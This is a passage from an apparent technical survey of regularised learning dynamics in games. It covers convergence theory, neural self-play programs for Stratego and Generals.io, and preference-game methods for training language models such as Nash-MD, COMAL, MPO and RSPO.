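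Such thresholds can be very high. A cruder criterion in *DICE* requires a penalty weight above N(2 − γ)R/(2(1 − γ)²) for N agents with rewards between −R and R. For three agents with γ = 0.9 and R = 1, that is 165. Action values differ by at most 20, so the equilibrium probabilities of two actions can differ by at most 13%, and the agents can learn little. The sharper condition α > L_c can be much less demanding, but the paper treats it mainly as a design principle for language models. It reports average gains of 4.3 and 8.5 percentage points for its two algorithms on reasoning and planning tasks. These gains support the algorithms but do not show that the condition held.

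### What uncoupled learning cannot do

No choice of penalty makes uncoupled learning rules, in which each player ignores the other players' payoffs, reach Nash equilibria in every game. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that such rules cannot guarantee convergence in all games, even when the equilibrium is unique (recounted in Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026, *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*). This is because a player must behave identically in two games that differ only in the others' payoffs, and behaviour that is stable in one can be unstable in the other.

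MMD is uncoupled, because each player needs only its own payoffs against the current policies. Its convergence under a large fixed penalty does not contradict the 2003 theorem, since the limit is a regularised equilibrium and not a Nash equilibrium. The theorem concerns rules that stay the same over time and depend only on the current policies, so it does not directly cover a falling penalty or a stored reference.

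The shape of the equilibrium set can also be an obstacle. An earlier impossibility theorem for convergence to Nash equilibrium used a degenerate finite game whose equilibria form a circle. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, find that dynamics converging to Nash equilibrium exist for all nondegenerate games, but that computing these dynamics is probably intractable. This fits the fact that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, which is why most researchers expect no fast method for all games.

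### A quadratic game with a loop of equilibria

Soleymani and colleagues extend the obstacle to non-concave games, where the usual target is a first-order equilibrium. At such a point, no player can improve its payoff to first order by a small feasible move, though a large move might still help. Their example is a zero-sum game in which each player picks a point in the cube [0, 1]³. The first player receives

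φ(x) + ½‖x − y‖², with φ(x) = x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₂,

where the subscripts now denote coordinates and the norm is Euclidean. The second player loses the same amount, so it wants to copy the first and chooses y = x. The quadratic term then has zero gradient, and the first-order equilibria are the pairs (x, x) at which x satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising φ on the cube.

These points are the centre of the cube and a closed loop of six edges:

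(0,0,0) → (1,0,0) → (1,1,0) → (1,1,1) → (0,1,1) → (0,0,1) → (0,0,0).

On the first edge, x = (t, 0, 0) and the gradient of φ is (0, t − 1, −t). Changing the first coordinate leaves φ unchanged. The other two coordinates are already at zero, and raising either would not increase φ. The same argument applies to the other edges.

No continuous learning rule can leave every first-order equilibrium fixed and also, after enough steps, bring all starting points into a thin tube around the loop or a small ball around the centre. To see why, consider a disc stretched across the loop inside the space of policies. The rule would move the disc continuously and leave its edge fixed, so the moved disc would fill the loop without leaving the tube, which is impossible because the tube has a hole. Soleymani and colleagues prove this in general for equilibrium sets with holes of any dimension. They also show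 that the obstacle persists under small changes to the game and for sets of approximate equilibria.

| | Hart and Mas-Colell | Soleymani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal that fails | Reaching a Nash equilibrium in every game | Making the whole set of first-order equilibria stable and globally attracting, if the set has a hole |
| Rules covered | Smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rules in continuous time that use only the current policies | Continuous, deterministic rules that keep every first-order equilibrium fixed, including projected gradient, extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods, with constant or changing steps |
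| Rules not covered | Rules with randomness or memory, and rules that use the others' payoffs | Random or discontinuous rules, rules that converge to a selected equilibrium, and rules that keep moving along the set |

Adding memory to the learning rule does not avoid the 2026 obstacle if the target set still has a hole once the stored values are included. The theorem does not apply to MMD with a fixed penalty, because that method's fixed points are regularised equilibria. It also does not affect zero-sum matrix games, whose equilibrium sets are convex and so have no holes.

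The theorem is compatible with last-iterate convergence from every start. Projected gradient ascent on φ alone, with a small step size, raises φ until the updates vanish, so by the compactness lemma every run approaches the set formed by the loop and the centre. However, some runs that start arbitrarily close to the centre first travel out to the loop, so the set is not stable and no fixed number of steps is enough to bring every run close to it.

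First-order equilibria can also be poor substitutes for Nash equilibria. In this game, no first-order equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. The value of φ is zero everywhere on the loop and −1/4 at the centre, so the first player always gains by jumping to a distant corner of the loop. For example, jumping from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) gains 1.5.

The result also implies that, for a continuous rule that keeps every first-order equilibrium fixed, no continuous function can be zero at exactly those equilibria and strictly decrease at every step elsewhere. A convergence proof that relies on such a function for all smooth zero-sum games must therefore contain an error.

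## Training neural-network game players

Stratego has an estimated 10^535 states, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), so no program can store a separate policy for each one. A neural network with weights θ instead computes the action probabilities from what the player has observed. Training adjusts θ to lower a loss, which the program estimates by playing games against itself.

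### From the exact update to a loss

Let π_old be the policy that played the sampled games, and let Â(a) be an estimate of the advantage of the chosen action a at decision point s. The neural version of MMD minimises the average over sampled decisions of

−r·Â(a) + α KL(π_θ‖ρ) + (1/η) KL(π_θ‖π_old), with r = π_θ(a|s)/π_old(a|s).

The ratio r corrects for sampling the action from π_old rather than π_θ. If the advantages are exact, the average of r·Â(a) over actions sampled from π_old equals ⟨π_θ, q⟩ minus a constant. The loss at each decision point is then the MMD objective with its sign reversed.

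With a uniform reference, the middle term is the entropy reward that many reinforcement-learning programs already use. The common version of PPO has no KL term for the step. It replaces r·Â with

min(r·Â, clip(r)·Â),

where clip(r) keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once an action with a positive advantage has become 1 + ε times as likely, making it likelier still does not lower the loss. PPO with an entropy reward therefore has a counterpart to each of MMD's three terms, as Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out.

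Clipping limits the step less than the KL term does. Suppose both players of the running game minimise the clipped loss exactly at every update, with α = 1, ε = 0.2 and a uniform reference. Near the regularised equilibrium the clip has no effect, so each player jumps to its regularised best response. As shown earlier, these jumps move the players away from the equilibrium. Further away, the clip shortens some of the jumps, and x₁ keeps swinging between about 0.4 and 0.6. With the KL term and η = 1/4, the same players converge.

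In practice, a program takes only a few small gradient steps on each batch of games, so the learning rate also limits how far the policy moves. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) left out the KL term that limits the size of each policy update, and training remained stable.

### What the theorems no longer cover

The MMD theorem assumes exact payoffs, but a network learns from sampled games and estimated values. Even in a Markov game without hidden information, the earlier bound allows a constant error E in the action values to leave a KL distance of up to 4E²/α². With α = 0.05, keeping this bound below 0.1 requires errors below 0.008. Common implementation details also change the penalty. For example, Straka and colleagues normalise the advantages in each batch. If this includes dividing by the standard deviation σ, a penalty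 weight of α in the loss is equivalent to ασ on the original payoff scale, so the target moves whenever σ changes.

The theorem also assumes that the learner updates every decision point at every step, whereas sampled play reaches only some of them. In 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex, the players have 27 million information sets in total. A run of 10 million steps can visit at most 37% of these, so the network has to generalise to the rest. A best-responding opponent can steer the game towards situations rarely reached in training.

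The set of policies that a network can represent is generally not convex. Suppose a network with a single weight θ sets the log-odds of the first action to θ in one state and 2θ in another. It can give that action probabilities (0.50, 0.50) or (0.73, 0.88) in the two states, but not their midpoint, (0.62, 0.69). The contraction proof compares the next policy with policies a small step from it towards z*, which the network may be unable to represent. The set may also not be compact, because a softmax output only approaches a pure policy as its logits diverge.

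The permitted step size is the last casualty. In their neural-network experiments, Sokota and colleagues set

ηₜ = αₜ = 0.05 · √(10,000,000/t)

after t time steps. For a matrix game with payoffs between −1 and 1, η = α is just within the MMD limit. But the earlier conditions for a falling penalty with noisy payoffs require η to fall faster than α, and their product to fall more slowly than 1/t. This schedule meets neither condition. The optimiser also only approximates the minimum of the loss, so the actual step can differ from the one that η specifies.

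The theory for action values in games with hidden information is incomplete even without neural networks. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that a policy-gradient method approaches a regularised equilibrium, but only in the best iterate.

### Estimating exploitability by training an opponent

Exact exploitability requires a best response to each player's policy, which is too expensive to compute in a very large game. Researchers instead freeze the policies x and y, train a new opponent against each, and measure how much these opponents win. In matrix notation, if training produces x̂ against y and ŷ against x, the estimate is

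x̂ᵀAy − xᵀAŷ.

This estimate cannot exceed the exploitability, because a best response does at least as well as any trained opponent. In the running game, suppose x and y are uniform and each new opponent learns to play its better action only 70% of the time. The estimate is then 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20, but the exploitability is 0.50.

A high estimate therefore shows that a policy is weak, but a low one may only mean that the opponent trained badly. Giving every method the same training budget makes a comparison fairer, but the ranking can still be wrong if one policy's weaknesses are harder to find than another's.

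The opponents' winnings are averages over a finite number of games, so an estimate can exceed the true value by chance. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the standard error is at most about 0.022 for 2,000 games and 0.003 for 100,000.

Papers also scale exploitability differently. Sokota et al. and Rudolph et al. report the average return of an opponent who plays each side half the time, which is half of exploitability as defined here. NashConv, another common measure, equals exploitability as defined here.

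### The first experiments and DeepNash

Sokota and colleagues compared MMD with PPO and neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which trains best responses to an average of past policies. They used 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players cannot see each other's moves. For each method, they trained five networks from different random seeds. They then trained an opponent against each network for 10 million steps with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and tested the opponent over 2,000 games. The table shows the opponent's average return, where 1 means it won every game.

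| Player | 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PPO, 10 million steps | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| NFSP, 10 million steps | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| MMD, 1 million steps | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| MMD, 10 million steps | 0.20 | 0.15 |

After 10 million steps, the trained opponent still won about 60% of its Dark Hex games against MMD. But MMD was far harder to exploit than the other methods, and it beat them in direct play.

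The comparison doesn't show why the methods performed differently. Sokota and colleagues tuned α and η for MMD but ran PPO with a software library's default settings and NFSP with settings from a Leduc poker example. MMD and PPO also differed in the direction of the KL term in their update steps. NFSP had one advantage because its program ruled out illegal moves, while MMD and PPO had to learn to avoid them.

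DeepNash applied regularised Nash dynamics to Stratego on a much larger scale, updating the reference after each round, as Physics Today describes. Its network has separate outputs for estimating a position's value, deploying the pieces, selecting a piece and moving it. It learns with Neural Replicator Dynamics, which changes each logit in proportion to the action's advantage, so rare actions can recover as quickly as they do under MMD.

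DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. It won 97% of its games against other programs and 84% against top human players, according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind's New AI Uses Game Theory to Trounce Humans in 'Stratego'*. These results measure the strength of the whole system, not how exploitable its policy was or how much the moving reference contributed.

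### The 2025 re-evaluation

Rudolph and colleagues asked whether PPO had done badly in such comparisons because of poor settings. They wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in five games with 6 to 27 million information sets: Liar's Dice, and two versions each of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. The programs use the sequence form and calculate payoffs as needed instead of storing the whole payoff matrix. One evaluation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

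The comparison covered seven algorithms, all using networks of the same size. MMD, PPO and its relative PPG are ordinary policy-gradient methods. The other four were regularised Nash dynamics, NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER. PSRO builds up a population of best responses, and ESCHER adapts counterfactual regret minimisation to neural networks.

For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each. They then reran the best five with ten new seeds each, so that a lucky run in the search would not decide the result. Across all algorithms and games, this came to 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

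MMD, PPO and PPG performed about equally well, and none of the other four methods beat them. NFSP and regularised Nash dynamics matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game.

These results suggest that PPO's poor performance in the earlier experiments came largely from its settings. Rudolph and colleagues started all three policy-gradient methods with the entropy weight from the MMD work, which is higher than is usual for single-agent problems. They varied the settings by multiplying them by random powers of two, so the entropy weight was never zero. The experiment therefore shows that how a method limits its steps matters little once it is tuned, but not what happens without the entropy term.

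It also does not settle whether moving the reference helps, because regularised Nash dynamics differs from MMD in much more than its reference. Preliminary runs also suggested that every method would keep improving after 10 million steps, and four of the five games are closely related.

### Superhuman play at low cost

In November 2025, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues presented Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost a few thousand dollars to train, in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. Montoro (2026), in *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia*, puts the cost at about $8,000. Earlier attempts cost millions and, in the developers' view, did not reach the level of the best human players.

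Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that the program trained on 163 million games against itself, about one thirty-fourth as many as DeepNash. Training took 16 graphics processors for a week. A second network, which estimates the opponent's hidden pieces, took four processors for four days. During a match, the program uses this second network to generate likely positions and simulate the consequences of its moves.

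Straka and colleagues describe the learning method as MMD with a falling learning rate and a falling entropy weight. The falling entropy weight amounts to a shrinking penalty for departing from a uniform reference. The developers of Ataraxos considered the exact schedules critical. Straka and colleagues compared three pairs of schedules for their own program, which plays the real-time strategy game Generals.io, and found similar playing strength. They ran each pair only once, so this is weak evidence that the exact shape of the schedules is unimportant.

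The Generals.io program trained for seven days on four GPUs and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It was trained with PPO's clipped loss and an entropy reward. Replacing the uniform reference policy with several hand-written ones brought no improvement.

Both programs play with a moving average of the network's weights instead of the last iterate. In the Generals.io program, the average covers roughly the last thousand updates. Although averaging weights is not the same as averaging policies, it can smooth out differences between similar networks. Straka and colleagues tested the averaged network against the latest one in three large training runs, playing 500 games at each checkpoint.

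| Stage of training | Lead of the averaged network | Expected score against the latest network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean from 4,000 to 39,000 updates | 65 Elo points | 59% |
| At 39,000 updates | 32 Elo points | 55% |

If the latest policy had converged, the two networks would play about equally well. The remaining gap suggests that the latest policy was still fluctuating, although less than before. The average played worse in the first few thousand updates because it still contained weights from early training.

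### NashDreamer

Holeček and Lisý tested whether players can learn from fewer real games by practising in a learned simulation. Their system, NashDreamer, trains a model of the game's rules from recorded play and uses it to generate imaginary games for the players. The players can learn by either regularised Nash dynamics (RNaD) or MMD.

In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, NashDreamer with RNaD matched the final exploitability of RNaD alone with about a quarter as many real interactions. In Leduc poker, the standard version did worse than RNaD alone because the model failed to learn the initial deal of the cards. Weakening two terms in the model's loss restored most of the performance, but the model still sometimes dealt the same card to both players.

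For two larger games, Holeček and Lisý estimated NashConv by training ten PPO opponents against each side for 3,000 gradient steps. They tested each opponent over 100,000 games and kept the best result for each side. The table gives the averages over ten training runs after 30,000 batches.

| Method | Reference | Goofspiel with 13 cards | Battleship on a 5×5 board |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Fixed | 0.73 | 1.02 |
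| NashDreamer with MMD | Fixed | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| RNaD | Reset | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| NashDreamer with RNaD | Reset | 0.17 | 1.17 |

In Goofspiel, a card game based on bidding, the learned model roughly halved RNaD's estimate. It also helped MMD in Battleship but made little difference in the other two cases. In direct play at Goofspiel, NashDreamer showed no advantage over the methods without a model. This is possible because a player can have weaknesses that its current opponent never exploits.

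RNaD did better than MMD in Goofspiel and worse in Battleship, so the results do not favour one kind of reference in general. The two algorithms also differ in where they place the penalty and what data they learn from, and MMD used the same generic settings in every game. Holeček and Lisý set out to measure the effect of the learned model, and their experiment isolates that effect.

RNaD's idealised convergence guarantee also provably carries over to the simulation if the model reproduces the game's structure correctly and stays fixed, but in practice the model keeps changing during training.

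### Testing the penalty itself

The table compares how each system uses the penalty and whether the results described here isolate its effect. MMPO is Kubíček and colleagues' method for games with continuous actions.

| System | Penalty | Reference | Test of the penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD in the 2022 experiments | KL, with falling weight | Fixed, uniform | No, other settings also differed |
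| DeepNash | KL, in the rewards | Reset each round | No, results cover the whole system |
| MMD, PPO and PPG in the re-evaluation | Entropy reward | Fixed, uniform | No, every run had a penalty |
| Ataraxos | Entropy reward, with falling weight | Fixed, uniform | No, match results cover the whole system |
| Generals.io program | Entropy reward, with falling weight | Fixed, uniform | No, all three schedules had a penalty |
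| NashDreamer | KL, in the rewards for RNaD and in the policy loss for MMD | Reset for RNaD, fixed for MMD | No, it tests the learned model |
| MMPO | KL and entropy reward | Replaced periodically | Yes, in three one-shot games |

Kubíček and colleagues trained neural networks with PPO, with and without the KL penalty towards a reference, in three games where each player chooses a number once. Each game has a pure equilibrium that ordinary gradient descent fails to reach. The penalty lowered exploitability by at least a factor of ten. Sampling noise kept the policies from reaching the exact equilibrium, and in one game exploitability remained high because even small deviations from equilibrium make a policy highly exploitable there.

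This is direct evidence that the penalty helps neural-network players, but these games have no hidden information revealed over time and no long sequences of decisions. Kubíček and colleagues also trained MMPO on a single graphics processor to play full-size two-player no-limit poker about as well as Slumbot, a leading poker program. This shows that the method works in a large game, but there is no matching run without the penalty.

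## Training language models on preference games

Developers usually finish training a language model with comparisons between pairs of answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a score to people's choices and train the model to earn high scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting policy. In a preference game, the model instead tries to give answers that are preferred to an opponent's. Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed training language models to play this game in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

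### The game

In a preference game, two policies π and π′ answer the same prompt, and the payoff of π against π′ is P(π ≻ π′), the probability that a rater prefers π's answer. A whole answer counts as one action, so each prompt gives a matrix game with an enormous number of actions. The two payoffs sum to 1, so subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum. The game is also symmetric, so a single network can play both sides.

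Any policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself. At a Nash equilibrium no opponent can do better than that, so a Nash policy π* satisfies P(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 for every rival π. This guarantee holds on average over raters and prompts, and only for the preferences that P describes. When both players use π, exploitability is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate against π exceeds 1/2.

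### Three answers in a cycle

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) tests algorithms on a game with three answers. B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, which can arise even if every rater is consistent. If three equal groups of raters rank the answers B-A-C, C-B-A and A-C-B from best to worst, then B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each by two to one.

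No score can represent a cycle, because B would have to score above A, A above C, and C above B. RLHF usually fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. If the data contains equal numbers of all three comparisons, C gets the highest score, so a policy that maximises the score always answers C and loses 80% of the time to one that always answers A. If 60% of the answers in the data are A and 20% each are B and C, the fitted model ranks B first instead. Munos and colleagues point out that, in general, a score depends on which policy generated the data, whereas a model of pairwise preferences does not, given enough data.

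At the Nash equilibrium all three answers win half the time, which gives the probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. A KL penalty moves the policy from this point to the regularised equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls a quantal response equilibrium even when the reference is not uniform. The table uses the reference (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the starting policy in Liu and colleagues' simulations.

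| Policy | A | B | C | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Reference | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 64% |
| Regularised equilibrium, α = 1 | 0.185 | 0.471 | 0.344 | 63% |
| Regularised equilibrium, α = 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.445 | 53% |
| Regularised equilibrium, α = 0.01 | 0.356 | 0.270 | 0.374 | 50.5% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.364 | 0.273 | 0.364 | 50% |

With payoffs between 0 and 1, a penalty weight of 1 leaves the policy almost where it started.

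### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues aim at the regularised equilibrium for a fixed reference ρ. Let s again be the step size of mirror descent on the penalised payoffs. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, has two stages:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference: m ∝ π^(1−αs) · ρ^(αs).
2. Take a multiplicative-weights step from m, using each answer's win rate against m: π_next(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(s · P(y ≻ m)).

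Ordinary mirror descent on the penalised payoffs differs only in measuring win rates against π instead of m.

Munos and colleagues prove that

KL(π*‖π_next) ≤ (1 − αs) KL(π*‖π) + 2s²,

where π* now denotes the regularised equilibrium. With steps of 2/(α(t + 2)), the KL distance after T steps is at most 8/(α²(T + 1)). The inequality has the same form as the one for noisy payoffs, although the payoffs here are exact. In the three-answer game with α = 0.1, it takes 80,000 steps to guarantee a distance of 0.01. The contraction lemma for ordinary mirror descent guarantees the same distance after 59.

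The extra term partly reflects a real error. At a fixed point of Nash-MD, π is the regularised best response to the mixture m, and m differs from π unless π equals the reference. With α = 0.1 and a constant step size of 1, Nash-MD settles at about (0.27, 0.26, 0.46) instead of the regularised equilibrium, (0.275, 0.280, 0.445). The step size must shrink over time to remove this error.

For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the mixing weight αs with a separate constant. A weight of 0 gives self-play, and a weight of 1 trains the model against the reference alone. They trained models to summarise texts from the TL;DR dataset and used a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The model with a weight of 0.125 beat every other model, winning 59% of comparisons with the self-play model and 60% with an RLHF baseline. The model trained against the reference alone won only 15% of its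 comparisons with the RLHF baseline. Munos and colleagues caution that the RLHF model was trained using a different kind of model of the preference data, so the comparison is not fair to either side. The experiment measures summary quality, not distance from equilibrium.

### Learning from pairs

Computing a mirror descent step directly would require every answer's win rate. Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), a method from 2024, avoids this by fitting the step to pairs. The model samples two answers from the current policy π, and a judge picks the winner y⁺ over the loser y⁻. Training then minimises the square of

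log[π_next(y⁺)/π_next(y⁻)] − (1 − αs) log[π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)] − αs log[ρ(y⁺)/ρ(y⁻)] − s/2.

If y beats y′ with probability p, the target is s/2 with probability p and −s/2 otherwise, so its average is s(p − 1/2). Averaging over opponents y′ drawn from π replaces p with y's win rate against the current policy. Given enough pairs and a network that can represent the result, the minimiser is therefore exactly the mirror descent step. The normalising constant cancels because only ratios appear.

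Without the reference term, the same idea gives iterative IPO, which implements the multiplicative weights algorithm. In Liu and colleagues' three-answer simulations, iterative IPO and SPPO, another approximation to multiplicative weights, cycled away from the Nash equilibrium. Iterative DPO, which relies on the Bradley–Terry model, jumped between nearly deterministic policies. INPO converged to the regularised equilibrium.

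### Moving the reference: COMAL

COMAL uses INPO to approximate the regularised equilibrium, makes the result the new reference, and repeats. This is the proximal-point method described earlier. COMAL was the only method that reached the Nash equilibrium in the simulations, which tested convergence directly in one small game.

The theorem assumes that some Nash policy gives positive probability to exactly the same answers as the initial policy. A language model gives every string positive probability, so this Nash policy would sometimes have to produce nonsense. Every answer, including the nonsense, would then have to win half the time against it. Real preferences almost certainly violate this condition. When resets are exact, the longer argument given earlier for zero-sum matrix games makes the assumption unnecessary.

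The current version of *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) adds a theorem for approximate solutions of each round and experiments with two larger models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. Both models trained for 18 iterations on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, with a new reference every six iterations. The judge was an equal mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, which can produce preference cycles though neither model can alone. The same judge scored the final answers to the test prompts.

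According to this judge, COMAL won at least 60% of its comparisons against every other method on Llama-3 and at least 56% on Qwen2.5. On Llama-3, COMAL also used stronger regularisation after the first round, so its advantage there may not come only from moving the reference. The Qwen2.5 results are better evidence that moving the reference helps, because all the iterative methods used the same regularisation strength throughout.

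The lead on Llama-3 is much smaller when GPT-4, which played no part in the training, judges the answers.

| Method on Llama-3 | COMAL's win rate against it, training judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6% | 48.6 | 33.0 |
| INPO | 64.2% | 51.6 | 41.0 |
| Iterative IPO | 60.2% | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| COMAL | 50% | 53.5 | 41.3 |

High win rates against a few rivals are also weak evidence of a Nash equilibrium. In the three-answer game, always choosing C beats the reference policy 64% of the time, while the Nash policy only ties with the reference policy. Researchers could test convergence by training a new opponent against the final policy and measuring how often that opponent wins, as they do for board games.

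The step sizes are also far larger than the theory allows. The Llama-3 runs start with step size s = 500 and weight α = 1/1,500, but at that weight COMAL's theorem for the inner loop allows s only up to about 0.0013. Training probably stops long before it minimises the loss, which would make the actual steps much shorter, but their size is unknown.

### Magnetic Preference Optimization

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO) also resets the reference, and solves each round with MMD. Its theorem states that the method converges to the Nash equilibrium of the original game, which the paper describes as unique. Uniqueness fails whenever two paraphrases fare equally well against every answer, as with the copied action in the running game. The proof also has the boundary gap described earlier.

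The implementation departs from the theorem in a more important way. To save memory, it uses one stored model as both the reference and the opponent, and replaces that model only at the end of a round. Solving such a round exactly gives

r_next(y) ∝ r(y) · exp(P(y ≻ r)/α),

which is multiplicative weights with step size 1/α. Its last iterate does not converge in a game with cycles. In the three-answer game with α = 0.1, one round moves the policy from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.04, 0.21, 0.75), and its KL distance from the Nash equilibrium rises from 0.12 to 0.60. Resetting to the true regularised equilibrium would have lowered the distance to 0.02. Stopping the round early shortens the step but does not change its direction.

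The language-model experiments measure answer quality and are too short to reveal such cycling. In the first, Gemma-2B trained for three rounds on prompts about safety, and a separate model rated how harmful its answers were. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the harm score fell from 6.37 to −11.38, where lower is safer. GPT-4o preferred the final model in 79.5% of comparisons and the starting model in 9.6%. Keeping the reference fixed gave clearly worse results. This fits the theory, but it may also be because a moving reference lets the policy travel further from its starting point. In the second experiment, four rounds of training raised Llama-3-8B's average on a set of general benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.0.

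### Linear convergence without a penalty

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025, *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*) apply optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) to preference games, without a penalty or resets. They prove that its last iterate converges linearly after an initial phase if some Nash equilibrium gives every answer positive probability. The step size must be below 1/(2L), where L is the largest amount by which any answer's win probability exceeds 1/2. Earlier work also required the equilibrium to be unique, and its constants grew exponentially as the smallest equilibrium probability fell, whereas the new constants grow only polynomially.

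When there are several equilibria, the policy converges to the one nearest the starting model in KL. The starting model therefore influences the result even though no penalty keeps the policy close to it.

In the three-answer game with a step of 1, each update reduces a small KL distance by about 5%. The guarantee is much weaker in large games. The bound on the length of the initial phase contains the factor 1/ε⁶, where ε is the smallest equilibrium probability. With 100 answers, ε is at most 0.01, so this factor is at least a trillion. The theorem also makes the same unrealistic assumption about nonsense answers as COMAL's.

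Chen and colleagues tested OMWU on random preference matrices with 10 answers and, using small neural networks, on matrices with 100. They measured exploitability, so these experiments do test convergence. In the games with 10 answers, OMWU converged linearly every time, while penalised methods levelled off at an error that depended on α. MPO and other methods that solve an inner problem at each step failed to converge, possibly because they took only ten gradient steps on it. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to train a language model. Such training would also have to use estimated win rates, which are noisy, and optimistic methods perform poorly with noise.

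### Finding answers that the model rarely gives

All these convergence theorems assume that the learner knows the win rate of every answer. In practice, it learns only about the answers it samples. If the reference rarely gives an answer that would beat the current policy, the learner may never discover it. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which INPO fails in this way. With α = 0.01, there is at least a 90% chance that its exploitability in the penalised game stays above a fixed constant for the first 1.8 billion samples. This number of samples grows like exp(1/(4α)), so lowering α to reduce the penalty's bias makes the problem much worse.

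ENPO adds two terms. One rewards the new policy for giving high probability to the learner's recent answers, which keeps its steps short. The other trains a separate policy to sample answers that the existing data give little information about. The regret bound grows like √T without the exponential factor. The bound assumes that the policy class is finite and contains the mirror descent steps, and that log-ratios between policies are bounded. The guarantee covers the best policy or a mixture of all the policies, so it is not a last-iterate result.

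Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a simpler version, DENPO, for three iterations of 20,000 prompts each and repeated every run three times. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval-2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The win rates are length-controlled, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Step size | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 45.8% | 44.3% |
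| 2 times the default | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| 4 times the default | 39.6% | 47.5% |
| 8 times the default | 26.8% | 47.9% |

The untrained model scored 28.6%. DENPO therefore tolerates much larger steps than INPO, although its best result is only about two points higher. The penalty weight also fell in the last two rows, so step size may not be the only cause of INPO's decline. The feedback came from a model that gives each answer a single score, so the preferences cannot form cycles. The experiment tests answer quality and stability, but not whether the method can find a mixed equilibrium.

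### Comparing penalties: RSPO

In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) keep the reference fixed and ask which penalty works best when added to the SPPO loss, which otherwise has none. They use "reverse KL" for KL(π‖ρ), the penalty used in MMD, and "forward KL" for KL(ρ‖π).

Tang and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence to the regularised equilibrium by applying Sokota and colleagues' theorem, which requires the penalty to be compatible with the step in the sense described earlier. Reverse KL meets this condition, but forward KL meets it only after scaling by the smallest probability in the reference, which is close to zero for whole answers from a language model. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that forward KL violates the condition. The step size in their update multiplies the payoff but not the penalty, so the effective penalty weight is the stated weight divided by the step size.

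The main experiment trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three iterations on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with PairRM, a small preference model, as the judge. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval-2. Self-BLEU measures the similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt, so lower values mean more variety.

| Penalty | Win rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.53% | 0.758 |
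| χ² divergence | 29.97% | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 34.21% | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.44% | 0.714 |

Reverse KL accounts for most of the improvement from 28.53% to 35.44%. Forward KL shortened the answers, but a stronger forward penalty used on its own lowered the win rate. The best penalty also raised the score from 38.77% to 43.66% on LLaMA-8B and from 50.54% to 51.83% on Gemma-2B. Tang and colleagues tuned the penalties but ran SPPO with its default settings, which may explain part of the difference. They measured answer quality and did not test convergence.

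### Keeping the penalty or removing its bias

The argument for removing the bias is that the regularised equilibrium no longer guarantees a win rate of at least 50%. In the three-answer game with α = 0.1, a rival can beat it 53% of the time. The shortfall comes from the reference policy, which nobody chose for how well it plays the game. If the preference model is accurate, training should aim for the original equilibrium.

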